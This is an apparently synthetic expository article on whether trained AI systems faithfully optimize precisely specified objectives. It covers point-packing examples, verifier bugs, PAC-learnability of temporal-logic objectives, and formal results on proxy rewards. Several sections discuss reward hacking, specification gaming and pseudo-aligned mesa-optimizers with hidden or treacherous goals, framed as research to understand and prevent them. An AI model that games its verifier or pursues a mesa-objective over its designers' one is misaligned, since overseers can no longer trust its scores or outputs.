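# Can trained systems be made to faithfully optimize a precisely specified mathematical objective?

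## What would it mean for a trained system to optimize a formal objective faithfully?

A formal objective is a goal stated precisely enough to determine mathematically how well any attempt meets it. Examples include proving a given theorem, meeting a program specification, and maximizing a function that assigns a number to each output. Engineers train many AI systems on such objectives because a computer can often check the results without human help. Faithful optimization means, roughly, that the trained system maximizes the function its designers wrote down. This definition combines several separate claims, and a system can satisfy some of them but not others.

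A small problem in geometry is enough to pull them apart. Place $n$ points in a square with sides of length 1 so that the smallest distance between any two points is as large as possible. The objective, written $U$, is

$$U(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\min_{i<j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert .$$

The answer for five points has a short proof. If the square is divided into four smaller squares with sides of 1/2, two of the five points must fall in the same small square, and they cannot be further apart than its diagonal, √2/2 or about 0.707. The four corners and the centre achieve exactly that distance, so no arrangement does better. Larger cases are much harder. When Nurmela and Östergård went through this proof in *Packing up to 50 Equal Circles in a Square*, mathematicians working by hand had settled only 14, 16, 25 and 36 of the cases with ten or more points, and computer proofs had reached 20. (Packing equal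 circles is the same problem, with the points as the circles' centres.) The objective is precisely specified, but nobody knows its maximum for most $n$.

### How training uses an objective

A trained system is a policy, a rule that turns an input (here the number $n$) into an output (here a list of $n$ positions). The rule contains adjustable numbers, written $\theta$, which training changes to reduce a training loss, a measure of how badly the policy does on the training examples. The loss need not involve $U$. For example, a team could collect the best arrangements on record and penalize the policy for every coordinate that differs from the recorded one, without using the distances between points at all.

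Reinforcement learning brings a score in. The training program samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and changes $\theta$ so that the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score, or reward, comes from a verifier, a program that grades outputs. When the policy is a language model and the verifier is something like an answer checker or a set of executable tests, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of models trained this way, gives the direction in which each update moves the parameters:

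$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ a sampled output, $r(x,y)$ the reward, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy produces $y$, and $J$ the average reward. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Suppose two sampled arrangements of five points score 0.70 and 0.50. Both scores are positive, so the formula as written favors making both arrangements more likely, with more weight on the better one. Most programs first subtract a baseline from each score, such as a running average of past scores. With a baseline of 0.60, the update makes the better arrangement more likely and the worse one less likely. Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a baseline that does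 not depend on the sampled output reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction.

This formula contains $r$, the number that some program returned, but not $U$, and $r$ only scales the changes to $\theta$. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or contain any information about how the verifier computed it. Any parameter setting that produces high-scoring outputs on the sampled inputs does equally well in training, and afterwards the policy can run without the verifier.

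### Encoding, attainment and pursuit

Encoding is the requirement that the verifier compute $U$, and it can fail even for simple geometry. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) compares several AI systems on a related problem, fitting 26 circles of any size into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Two public checkers for this task tolerate constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, while the checker in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve tolerates no overlap, so strictly they encode different objectives. The difference hardly matters here. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports a packing found with slack of 10⁻⁶, and shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁸ made it exact and reduced the sum of radii by 0.00000026.

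Rounding can do more harm. In a 7-by-7 grid, the smallest distance between points is 1/6, and another arrangement of 49 points makes it slightly larger. A verifier that rounds to two decimals returns 0.17 for both, so training against it would not favor the better arrangement.

A mistake in the verifier's mathematics is even worse. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator keeps the ones that score well. One problem was to find the fewest triangles a graph can have at each density of edges. The researchers scored each attempt by joining 100 achievable points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath, where a smaller area was better. But the true boundary is not convex, so a straight line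 between two achievable points can pass through values that no graph achieves. The run produced an area smaller than the proven optimum. When the researchers replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph, the search converged on the correct curve.

Designers also break encoding on purpose. In the point problem $U$ depends only on the closest pair, so moving any other point a little usually changes nothing, and a search gets no guidance from most of its moves. A common remedy is to minimize a smoother quantity, such as the sum of $1/\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^{\alpha}$ over all pairs. Georgiev and colleagues note that on a sphere this turns into the problem of maximizing the smallest distance as $\alpha$ grows without limit. For any fixed $\alpha$ it is a proxy, a quantity that goes along with $U$ most of the time and can have its best arrangement somewhere else. Bérczi (2026),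 in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, found shaping of this sort necessary, since without it the search tended to stall or to exploit loopholes in the evaluator. He also warns that changing the scoring code changes the meaning of the experiment. (How much damage a small mismatch can do under heavy optimization has a theory of its own.)

Attainment requires that the outputs score high on $U$ itself, on new inputs as well as the ones in training. The natural measure is regret, the best achievable score minus the policy's score. Suppose a policy trains on arranging 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 points in a square and learns the rule "use a square grid". Its regret is zero on every training case, since the grid is optimal for square numbers up to 36. The grid is not optimal for any larger square number, which Nurmela and Östergård settled by finding a better arrangement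 of 49 points. Graham and Lubachevsky's *Repeated Patterns of Dense Packings of Equal Disks in a Square* reports the same thing in other families, again with no warning in the smaller cases. The regular pattern for $k^2-1$ points appears to be the best through 35 but is not optimal at 48, and the pattern for $k(k+1)$ points holds through 56 but is not optimal at 72. The claims of optimality are mostly conjectures from computer experiments, while the failures are more secure because one better arrangement is enough to show them.

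A system can also fail to reach the optimum simply because the problem is hard. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on the spherical version with the correct score. It matched the known optimum for 3, 7 and 12 points, but at 200 points it reached 0.26082, about 0.07% below the best known value of 0.26099.

Pursuit requires the system to choose its outputs because of $U$. A table of the proven optimal arrangements for up to 20 points has perfect attainment over that range, but it doesn't pursue $U$ because it never compares distances. A program that moves points, measures the distances between them and keeps the improvements does pursue $U$, though it might return the same coordinates. Real systems can combine the two approaches. The programs that AlphaEvolve evolved for the sphere often handled certain small numbers of points case by case and ran an optimization procedure for the rest.

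Outputs on familiar inputs cannot distinguish the table from the search, so researchers test how the system responds to a change. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a stream fails this test. In the point problem, for example, one could count horizontal separation double, which is equivalent to stretching the square into a 2-by-1 rectangle. With four points, the corners were optimal in the square, with a smallest distance of 1. After stretching they still give 1, but a zigzag that alternates between the bottom and top edges in equal steps gives √13/3, about 1.20. A system that compares distances should move to the zigzag, while one that has memorized the corners will stay there. The change has to reach the system through its input. A network with the ordinary distance formula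 fixed in its weights would keep optimizing the old $U$, and an experimenter could mistake it for a memorizer.

Such experiments have been run on real policies. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated robots whose policy receives a learned direction towards the goal. With the policy frozen, reversing that direction cut success from 45.8% to 0.2% in a U-shaped maze. In a puck-pushing task, it cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often. The policy clearly steers by the direction it receives. This is the right kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that the policy pursues $U$, because the direction is a learned signal and not the objective itself. Even without the reversal, the policy failed more than half the time. A system can respond to a goal and still miss it because it lacks skill or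 has false beliefs. For this reason, *Math for AI safety* (2026), which calls for mathematical definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs, separates the agent's utility function from its world-model. Its example is a pizza drone with a mislabelled map, which gives the drone a false model of the world.

Some behavioural definitions count a system as directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing this utility function" predicts what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that these definitions fail when the goal is out of reach. If a mouse has no way to get any cheese, wandering at random serves the goal as well as anything else would, so the definition cannot distinguish a mouse that is seeking cheese from one that is just wandering. The alternative is to look inside the system for a process that compares options, which is more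 direct in principle but much harder with a large neural network.

How much it matters whether a system pursues its objective depends on how the system will be used. If an exact verifier checks every output before anyone relies on it, a memorizer does little harm, because the verifier rejects its bad answers or reveals their low scores. Pursuit matters most where nobody can check the outputs, since the only evidence is then good behaviour on past inputs, and whether that behaviour will continue depends on the reason for it.

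### Faithful to which function?

Suppose the programmer forgets to make the verifier check that the points lie inside the square. A policy that spreads its points a million units apart then gets a score of a million, and reinforcement learning will push it towards arrangements like that. This is reward hacking, which means raising the verifier's score in a way that does not raise the true objective, or that lowers it. The policy is faithful to the code but not to $U$, because its arrangements are not legal.

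Two people could agree on every fact of this case and still disagree about whether the system "faithfully optimized its objective", because one means the program and the other means the mathematical formula. This part of the dispute is about words, and they can resolve it by saying which function they mean. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and whether the geometry case fits depends on whether the specification is the code or the formula. An experiment can answer the remaining factual question of which one the system's choices follow where the code and the formula differ.

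A system can optimize an objective faithfully even if the objective is the wrong one. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. Faithful optimization concerns the step from the specified objective to the behaviour. For example, a planner might want to place five fire stations in a square town, with sides one unit long, so that nobody lives far from a station, but specify the objective as maximizing the smallest distance between stations. A faithful system would put the stations at the four corners and the centre, leaving people at the middle of each side half a unit from the nearest one. Just four stations, one at the centre of each quarter of the town, would bring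 everyone within 0.354 units. Better training would not fix this, because the planner specified the wrong function.

### Where the question came from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for distinguishing what training selects for from what the trained system aims at. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though a human designer optimized it to keep water in. The training process is an optimizer, and the training criterion is its base objective. If the network it produces also performs such a search, the network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word used as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective.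 Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend.

Hubinger and colleagues' standard example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects. They call such a system pseudo-aligned. Their case was deliberately theoretical, and they said the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood.

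This vocabulary does not exactly match the three tests. The base objective is whatever the verifier rewards, so with a formal $U$ the outer problem includes two possible mismatches, one between what people want and $U$, and another between $U$ and the verifier's code. The inner problem is only one kind of pursuit failure, since a lookup table can fail to optimize $U$ without having a mesa-objective.

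Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) tries to turn the worry into a mathematical problem. The core of the problem is that nothing formally connects the outer objective to the mesa-objective. A rich space of possible programs contains some mesa-optimizers with bad goals, and some of these score very well. A powerful search keeps only programs that score very well, so training might find a bad one. This argument shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Demski's complaint was that nobody could supply a theorem to rule it out.

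Favouring simple programs would help exclude hidden goals if such goals made programs longer, but Demski doubted this because a few lines of inserted code might be enough to turn a harmless program into a treacherous one. Favouring small, fast programs did not obviously help either. A lookup table grows exponentially with input size, so pressure towards small circuits selects for clever algorithms over tables. A more hopeful idea was to keep many candidate programs and act only when they agree, which prevents a bad candidate from controlling the output as long as at least one of the others is accurate and harmless.

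Demski also listed ways to define the problem without settling what a mesa-optimizer is. The simplest treats it as generalization error. A strong enough guarantee of accuracy on new inputs would exclude the bad outcomes however the system worked internally, so a system that attained the objective completely enough would not also need to pursue it. An ordinary guarantee of low average error is weaker, since the few remaining errors could occur at the moments that matter most. Tamsin Leake, whose research programme aims to give an AI a fully formal goal, later listed "formal inner alignment" among the problems still to be solved. This means building a system that actually maximizes such a goal when run.

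## Which formal objectives can be learned at all?

Learning theory guarantees that some formal objectives can be attained. For others, it proves that no algorithm can have such a guarantee, even though the objective is exact and the verifier has no bugs. The difference is roughly whether a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to determine the score.

### The PAC guarantee

The theory models an environment as a Markov decision process. This has $S$ states, $A$ actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. The learner starts with the list of states and actions but not the probabilities. It can only try actions, observe where they lead, and go back to the starting state when it needs to. After $N$ such samples it outputs a policy $\hat\pi$. The algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any $\varepsilon>0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and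 1,

$$\Pr\left(V^{\hat\pi}\ge V^{*}-\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $V^{\hat\pi}$ is the policy's expected score on $U$, and $V^{*}$ is the best expected score any policy can achieve. So the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, which allows for an unlucky run of samples.

The number $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, $S$ and $A$, but not on the transition probabilities. This restriction causes most of the difficulty. It is needed because the learner does not know the probabilities, so it could not use a bound that depended on them to decide when to stop sampling.

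PAC algorithms exist for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps $H$. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the amount of data they need as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as much.

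### Objectives with and without a deadline

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating exactly what should happen over time. A formula is true or false of an infinite run through the environment, and the objective is to maximize the probability that it is true. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators such as X (at the next step), F (eventually) and G (always). "Eventually reach the goal" is written F goal. Because LTL has no numbers, "reach the goal within ten steps" is written out as goal ∨ X goal ∨ XX goal, and so on up to ten X's.

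A formula is finitary, or finite-horizon, if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. The ten-step deadline is finitary because every run has either met or missed it after ten steps. F goal (eventually reach the goal) and G safe (always stay safe) are not finitary, since a run that has missed the goal for a million steps might still reach it, and a run that has been safe for that long might still fail. Many ordinary control tasks are not finitary as people naturally state them. For example, keeping a pole balanced is G up, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up.

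*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. The proof that finitary objectives are learnable builds on the algorithms for tasks of fixed length. An automaton tracks the run's progress towards satisfying the formula, the learner treats the automaton's state as part of the environment's state, and it receives a reward of 1 for success. The automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula, so a learnable objective can still be hard to learn in practice.

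### Two environments that no fixed number of samples can tell apart

For the negative half, imagine an agent whose objective is to eventually reach the exit of a room with two buttons. In one environment, each press of the left button opens the exit with probability $p$, and each press of the right button drops the agent into a dead end with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent can press again. In the other environment, the buttons' effects are swapped.

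The best policy is to keep pressing the correct button, which eventually succeeds with probability 1 however small $p$ is. Pressing the wrong button forever leads to the dead end with probability 1. Only a rare event can reveal which button is correct.

If $N$ presses have produced neither outcome, the learner's data look the same in both environments. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be within $\varepsilon<1/2$ of the optimum in both. In at least one of them, then, the learner fails at least half the time when it has seen nothing happen. The probability of seeing nothing is at least $(1-p)^N$. A PAC algorithm therefore needs $\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta$, which gives

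$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

With $\delta=0.1$, this is 1,609 samples for $p=0.001$ and about 1.6 million for $p=10^{-6}$. For any $N$ the user fixes in advance, $N$ samples are too few if $p$ is small enough.

A deadline removes the problem by limiting how much an event too rare to observe can affect the score. Suppose the agent has to reach the exit within ten presses. If $p=0.001$, even the best policy succeeds only about 1% of the time, so the wrong button is also good enough when $\varepsilon=0.1$. The choice matters only when $p$ is above roughly 0.0105, and then the agent can pick the correct button with probability 0.9 after 153 presses, tossing a coin if nothing happens.

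Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. They show that each such formula has a pattern of behaviour that gives one verdict if it repeats forever, but that a different continuation could reverse this verdict after any number of repetitions. They then build a pair of environments around that pattern, in which the same rare transition decides which way the run goes.

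They also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combined five ways of turning LTL into rewards with three standard learning methods. They trained each one repeatedly on the two-action problem and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum. In the plotted results, this share rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the number needed to reach 90% climbed steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Results were similar for the other algorithms and in a grid world with traps. The theorem allows this kind of learning, but a user who doesn't know $p$ cannot tell how long to train.

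Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved the weaker result that no PAC algorithm covers all safety objectives. They connect this to a lack of robustness, meaning that with some safety objectives, the best policy for a very slightly wrong model of the environment can score 0 in the real one. For example, if one action keeps an agent safe with probability exactly 1 at each step and another with probability 0.999999, no finite sample can rule out a difference that small, yet an agent that always takes the first action stays safe forever and one that always takes the second is certain to fail eventually.

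If the transition probabilities are known, established methods can compute the best policy for an LTL objective directly. Partial knowledge also helps. If every nonzero transition probability is known to be at least 0.001, then 1,609 samples are enough in the button example, and PAC algorithms exist for reaching a goal in general. Another option is an algorithm that reports the $\varepsilon$ it achieved within its time budget, though this may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

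### Objectives whose distant future hardly counts

An objective without a strict deadline is still learnable if the distant future has little effect on the score. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every $\varepsilon$ there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

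The proof cuts each run off after $H$ steps and scores it as if a fixed, arbitrary continuation followed. This changes the score by a small, known amount and leaves a task of fixed length, which existing algorithms can learn. The result also covers every computable objective, meaning one whose score a program can approximate to any requested accuracy by reading the run step by step. The program must produce each approximation after finitely many steps, so every computable objective is uniformly continuous and $H$ can be computed.

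The most common example is discounted reward, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from step $H$ onwards adds up to at most

$$\sum_{t=H}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ this is $100\times 0.99^H$, which falls below 0.1 at $H=688$. A learner can ignore everything after 688 steps and lose less than 0.1 out of a maximum total of 100. To finish within 0.1 of the optimum overall, it must also allow for its own estimation error. If it reserves half of the 0.1 for that error, the cut-off rises to 757 steps.

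The objective F goal fails the continuity test because two runs can be identical for any number of steps, after which one reaches the goal and scores 1 while the other never reaches it and scores 0.

The 2023 result requires only that some finite bound exist on the resources needed for learning, however large, and its general construction treats every possible history as a separate state. With two states and two actions, there are $4^{690}$ histories of 690 steps, or about $10^{415}$. Ordinary discounted reward has much more efficient algorithms because the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. For an unfamiliar computable objective, though, the theorem may establish only that learning is possible in principle.

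Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an objective to be learnable. Yang and colleagues give the example of a discontinuous objective that scores 0 for the single infinite sequence abaabaaab… and 1 for everything else. A policy with finite memory, acting in a finite environment, has no chance of producing that exact sequence forever, so all such policies are optimal and there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in use that works like this.

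### Translating logic into rewards

Most practical reinforcement learning algorithms maximize rewards, so the obvious approach to an LTL objective is to translate it into rewards and run one of these algorithms. Such a translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that maximizes the rewards also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. If the translation doesn't preserve optimality, even a perfect learner can end up with a policy that is suboptimal for the formula.

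In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a scheme that used an automaton and a simple discounted reward. Hahn and colleagues proved in 2019 that this scheme does not guarantee optimal behaviour, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026).

Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward can faithfully capture even the objective "eventually reach the goal". For example, suppose one action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently. Another action leads to a waiting room, which the agent leaves for the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. Waiting satisfies the objective better because it succeeds with probability 1. But if reaching the goal at step $k$ earns a reward of $0.99^k$, the expected reward is 0.891 for the first action and only about 0.089 for waiting, so a reward maximizer should choose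 the first action.

Raising the discount factor above about 0.99989 fixes this case, and a slower waiting room then breaks it again. The proof covers every discounted reward, including rewards that depend on the whole history. Several later schemes accept the limitation and include adjustable discount factors, with the property that the optimal policy becomes correct for the LTL formula once the factors are close enough to 1. How close is enough depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe these objectives as proxies for the LTL objective, and prove that one of them is PAC-learnable at any fixed setting. The guarantee, however, is for the proxy. (How much a policy can lose by maximizing a slightly wrong reward is a separate question.)

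Averaging rewards over an endless run works better, because a finite delay does not affect the long-run average. For "eventually reach the goal", the agent can receive a reward of 1 at every step after it first reaches the goal. The average is then 1 for runs that succeed and 0 for the rest. This needs a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the run so far and sets the reward at each step.

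"Visit the goal infinitely often" is a harder objective. Suppose one action leads to constant visits with probability 0.9 and to none otherwise, while another guarantees one visit every thousand steps. A reward of 1 per visit, averaged over time, favours the first action by 0.9 to 0.001, but the second satisfies the objective with probability 1 and the first only with probability 0.9. Alur and colleagues showed that no reward machine can avoid this kind of mistake in every environment if its only input is whether the agent is at the goal.

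They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better. Le and colleagues (2024) proved that it can in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. Their result covers all omega-regular objectives, which are those a finite automaton can check on infinite runs. These include all LTL objectives.

Memory is essential even in a fully known environment. For example, suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward doesn't depend on the past, a car that visits once and then stays at home forever has the same average reward as one that never leaves home.

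The general machine records every transition so far and uses this record to identify loops the agent could stay in forever while satisfying the objective. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the designated actions for such a loop. If the agent departs from them, the reward is 0 until the machine records a new transition. A policy's average reward is at most its probability of satisfying the objective, and the best achievable values of the two are equal. So a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best probability of success.

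This solves the encoding problem, but the machine can be exponentially large. It cannot produce a PAC guarantee, because average reward isn't PAC-learnable either.

### Guarantees in the limit

An algorithm can still be guaranteed to learn an optimal policy eventually, but with no bound on how long that takes. Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems, where round $k$ uses a discount factor of $1-1/k$, an error tolerance of $1/k$ and a failure probability of $1/k^2$. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Since the discount factor also approaches 1 and the tolerance approaches 0, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies from some round onwards. Nobody running it can tell when it has reached that round, and the rounds take more work as the discount factor rises. At a discount factor of 0.999, the horizon for an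 error of 0.1 is already about 9,200 steps.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, obtain a similar guarantee more directly. Reaching a goal becomes PAC-learnable if the smallest nonzero transition probability is known, so their algorithm guesses it. In stage $k$, it assumes this probability is at least $1/2^k$ and aims for a policy within $1/2^k$ of optimal, allowing a failure probability of $1/2^k$.

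Suppose the true smallest probability is 0.001 and, among policies that pick a fixed action in each state (the kind the algorithm outputs), the best suboptimal one is 0.01 worse than the optimum. From stage 10 onwards, the guess is low enough and the tolerance is too small for any suboptimal policy to pass. The chance that any of these stages fails is then at most $1/2^9$, or about 0.2%. This explains what determines the time to success, which the earlier proof did not, but it doesn't supply a stopping rule, because the learner doesn't know either number. The guarantee is still stronger than that of a 2025 algorithm for LTL by Majumdar and colleagues, which, according to Palasamudram and colleagues, can produce non-optimal policies infinitely often.

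Other recent work gets further by restricting the environment. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, assume the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes dead ends like the one in the button example. They also consider only objectives that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as visiting a charging station infinitely often. Under these conditions their method converges to an optimal policy within a single lifetime, without resets. These assumptions suit a robot that patrols a building better than one that handles explosives, whose mistakes may be permanent.

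### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results matter less for some current systems than they might seem to. A language model that writes a proof works in an environment with known dynamics, since each step appends a token (a word or piece of a word) to the text. The output has a maximum length, and a proof checker can then accept or reject it. "Produce a proof of at most 10,000 tokens that the checker accepts" is therefore a finitary objective, and the 2021 theorem poses no obstacle to learning it. A controller that must keep a power grid stable forever, in conditions its designers cannot fully model, is much closer to the cases that the impossibility results cover.

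The number of states is a more serious obstacle for the language model. The PAC bounds for small environments grow with this number, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of only 20 tokens. No training run will visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

Aiming only for the best policy within a limited class does not help by itself. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a "no free lunch" result that sample-efficient PAC learning is impossible without further assumptions about the environment or the policy class. Some assumptions do make it possible. For instance, if the environment's behaviour is linear in $d$ known features, the survey of PAC guarantees gives a rate of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$, which does not depend on the number of states. No one has shown that the problems on which companies train large networks have a structure like this.

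The theorems also assume an algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy from its data. Gradient training of a deep network doesn't guarantee this, and the network may not even be able to represent the best policy. Kazemi and colleagues cite an argument that when it can't, discounted reward is not a well-posed objective for tasks that never end. One representable policy may do better from some states and another from others, and discounted reward doesn't determine which is best overall. Good results from deep networks are therefore experimental evidence that the theory neither predicts nor contradicts.

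Even where a PAC guarantee holds, it concerns the environment that supplied the samples. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) widens this somewhat. It considers a policy that receives its task as an input, in the form of a finite automaton, and shows that the combined problem is PAC-learnable if the underlying environment is and the set of possible tasks is finite. But a change in the environment's own dynamics would still void the guarantee. (Training for low regret in the worst of many environments is one attempt to get more.)

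Finally, PAC guarantees concern how well a policy scores on the objective, not whether it pursues that objective. In a small environment, a policy can meet the guarantee even if it is just a lookup table with one action per state. The guarantee also concerns an average over runs, so a policy that does something disastrous in 1% of them can still be within 0.01 of a perfect score. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves less room for such failures, but when the data required grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes ten thousand times as much data.

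## How much does a small error in the reward matter?

A verifier does little harm if its error is small on every output. If its score $\tilde U$ never differs from $U$ by more than $c$, a policy that maximizes $\tilde U$ falls at most $2c$ short of the best possible $U$, because $\tilde U$ is at most $c$ too high for the chosen output and at most $c$ too low for the true optimum. In the point problem, for example, rounding distances to two decimals changes them by at most 0.005, so the policy loses at most 0.01.

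Few proxies come with a bound like this. More often they are accurate on ordinary outputs and badly wrong on a few unusual ones. The checker that doesn't test whether the points lie inside the square is right about every legal arrangement, but its highest scores all go to illegal ones. So the average error on ordinary outputs reveals little about what will happen in training. Which outputs the verifier scores too highly, and whether training can find them, matter more.

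### Proxies that are always safe to improve

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected true reward and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi),$$

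so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Two rewards that rank all policies identically are unhackable, and so is any pair in which one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. The question is whether anything else qualifies.

Their example is a robot that earns 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A plan that scores higher than another on this proxy does so by at least 1, and the kitchen adds at most 1 to the other plan's true reward, so the other plan can tie but not come out ahead. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns 2 instead of 1.

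If the robot can act randomly, even the safe proxy is hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, if the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, if it includes some policy along with every small change to that policy's action probabilities), then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable rank the policies identically.

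The proof is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. It mixes a plan that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both. As the weight on the best plan rises from 0 to 1, both scores rise steadily, so any other policy ties with some mixture on the proxy and with some mixture on the true reward. If these two mixtures differ, any mixture between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the two rewards hackable. If the two mixtures are the same for every policy, both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

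Even among policies that do well on the proxy, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen but skips the bedroom 1% of the time scores 1.99 on the proxy and 2.99 on the true reward. Both are within 0.01 of the proxy's maximum, but the proxy ranks the first robot higher even though the second has the higher true reward.

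With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this second theorem, which needs policies whose visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a reward that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. A neural network is an intermediate case. It can represent infinitely many policies, but if it has far fewer weights than the environment has states, it cannot vary every action probability independently, so the impossibility theorem does not strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set with this kind of restriction that allows a useful unhackable proxy and another that doesn't.

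The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never go from one to the other. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change by accident. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not predict how often hacking will happen.

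### Why the true score rises and then falls

In practice the true score often improves for a while before it gets worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically. The paper represents each policy by its discounted visit counts. The possible counts form a convex solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. Expected reward is linear on this solid, so it increases in one fixed direction.

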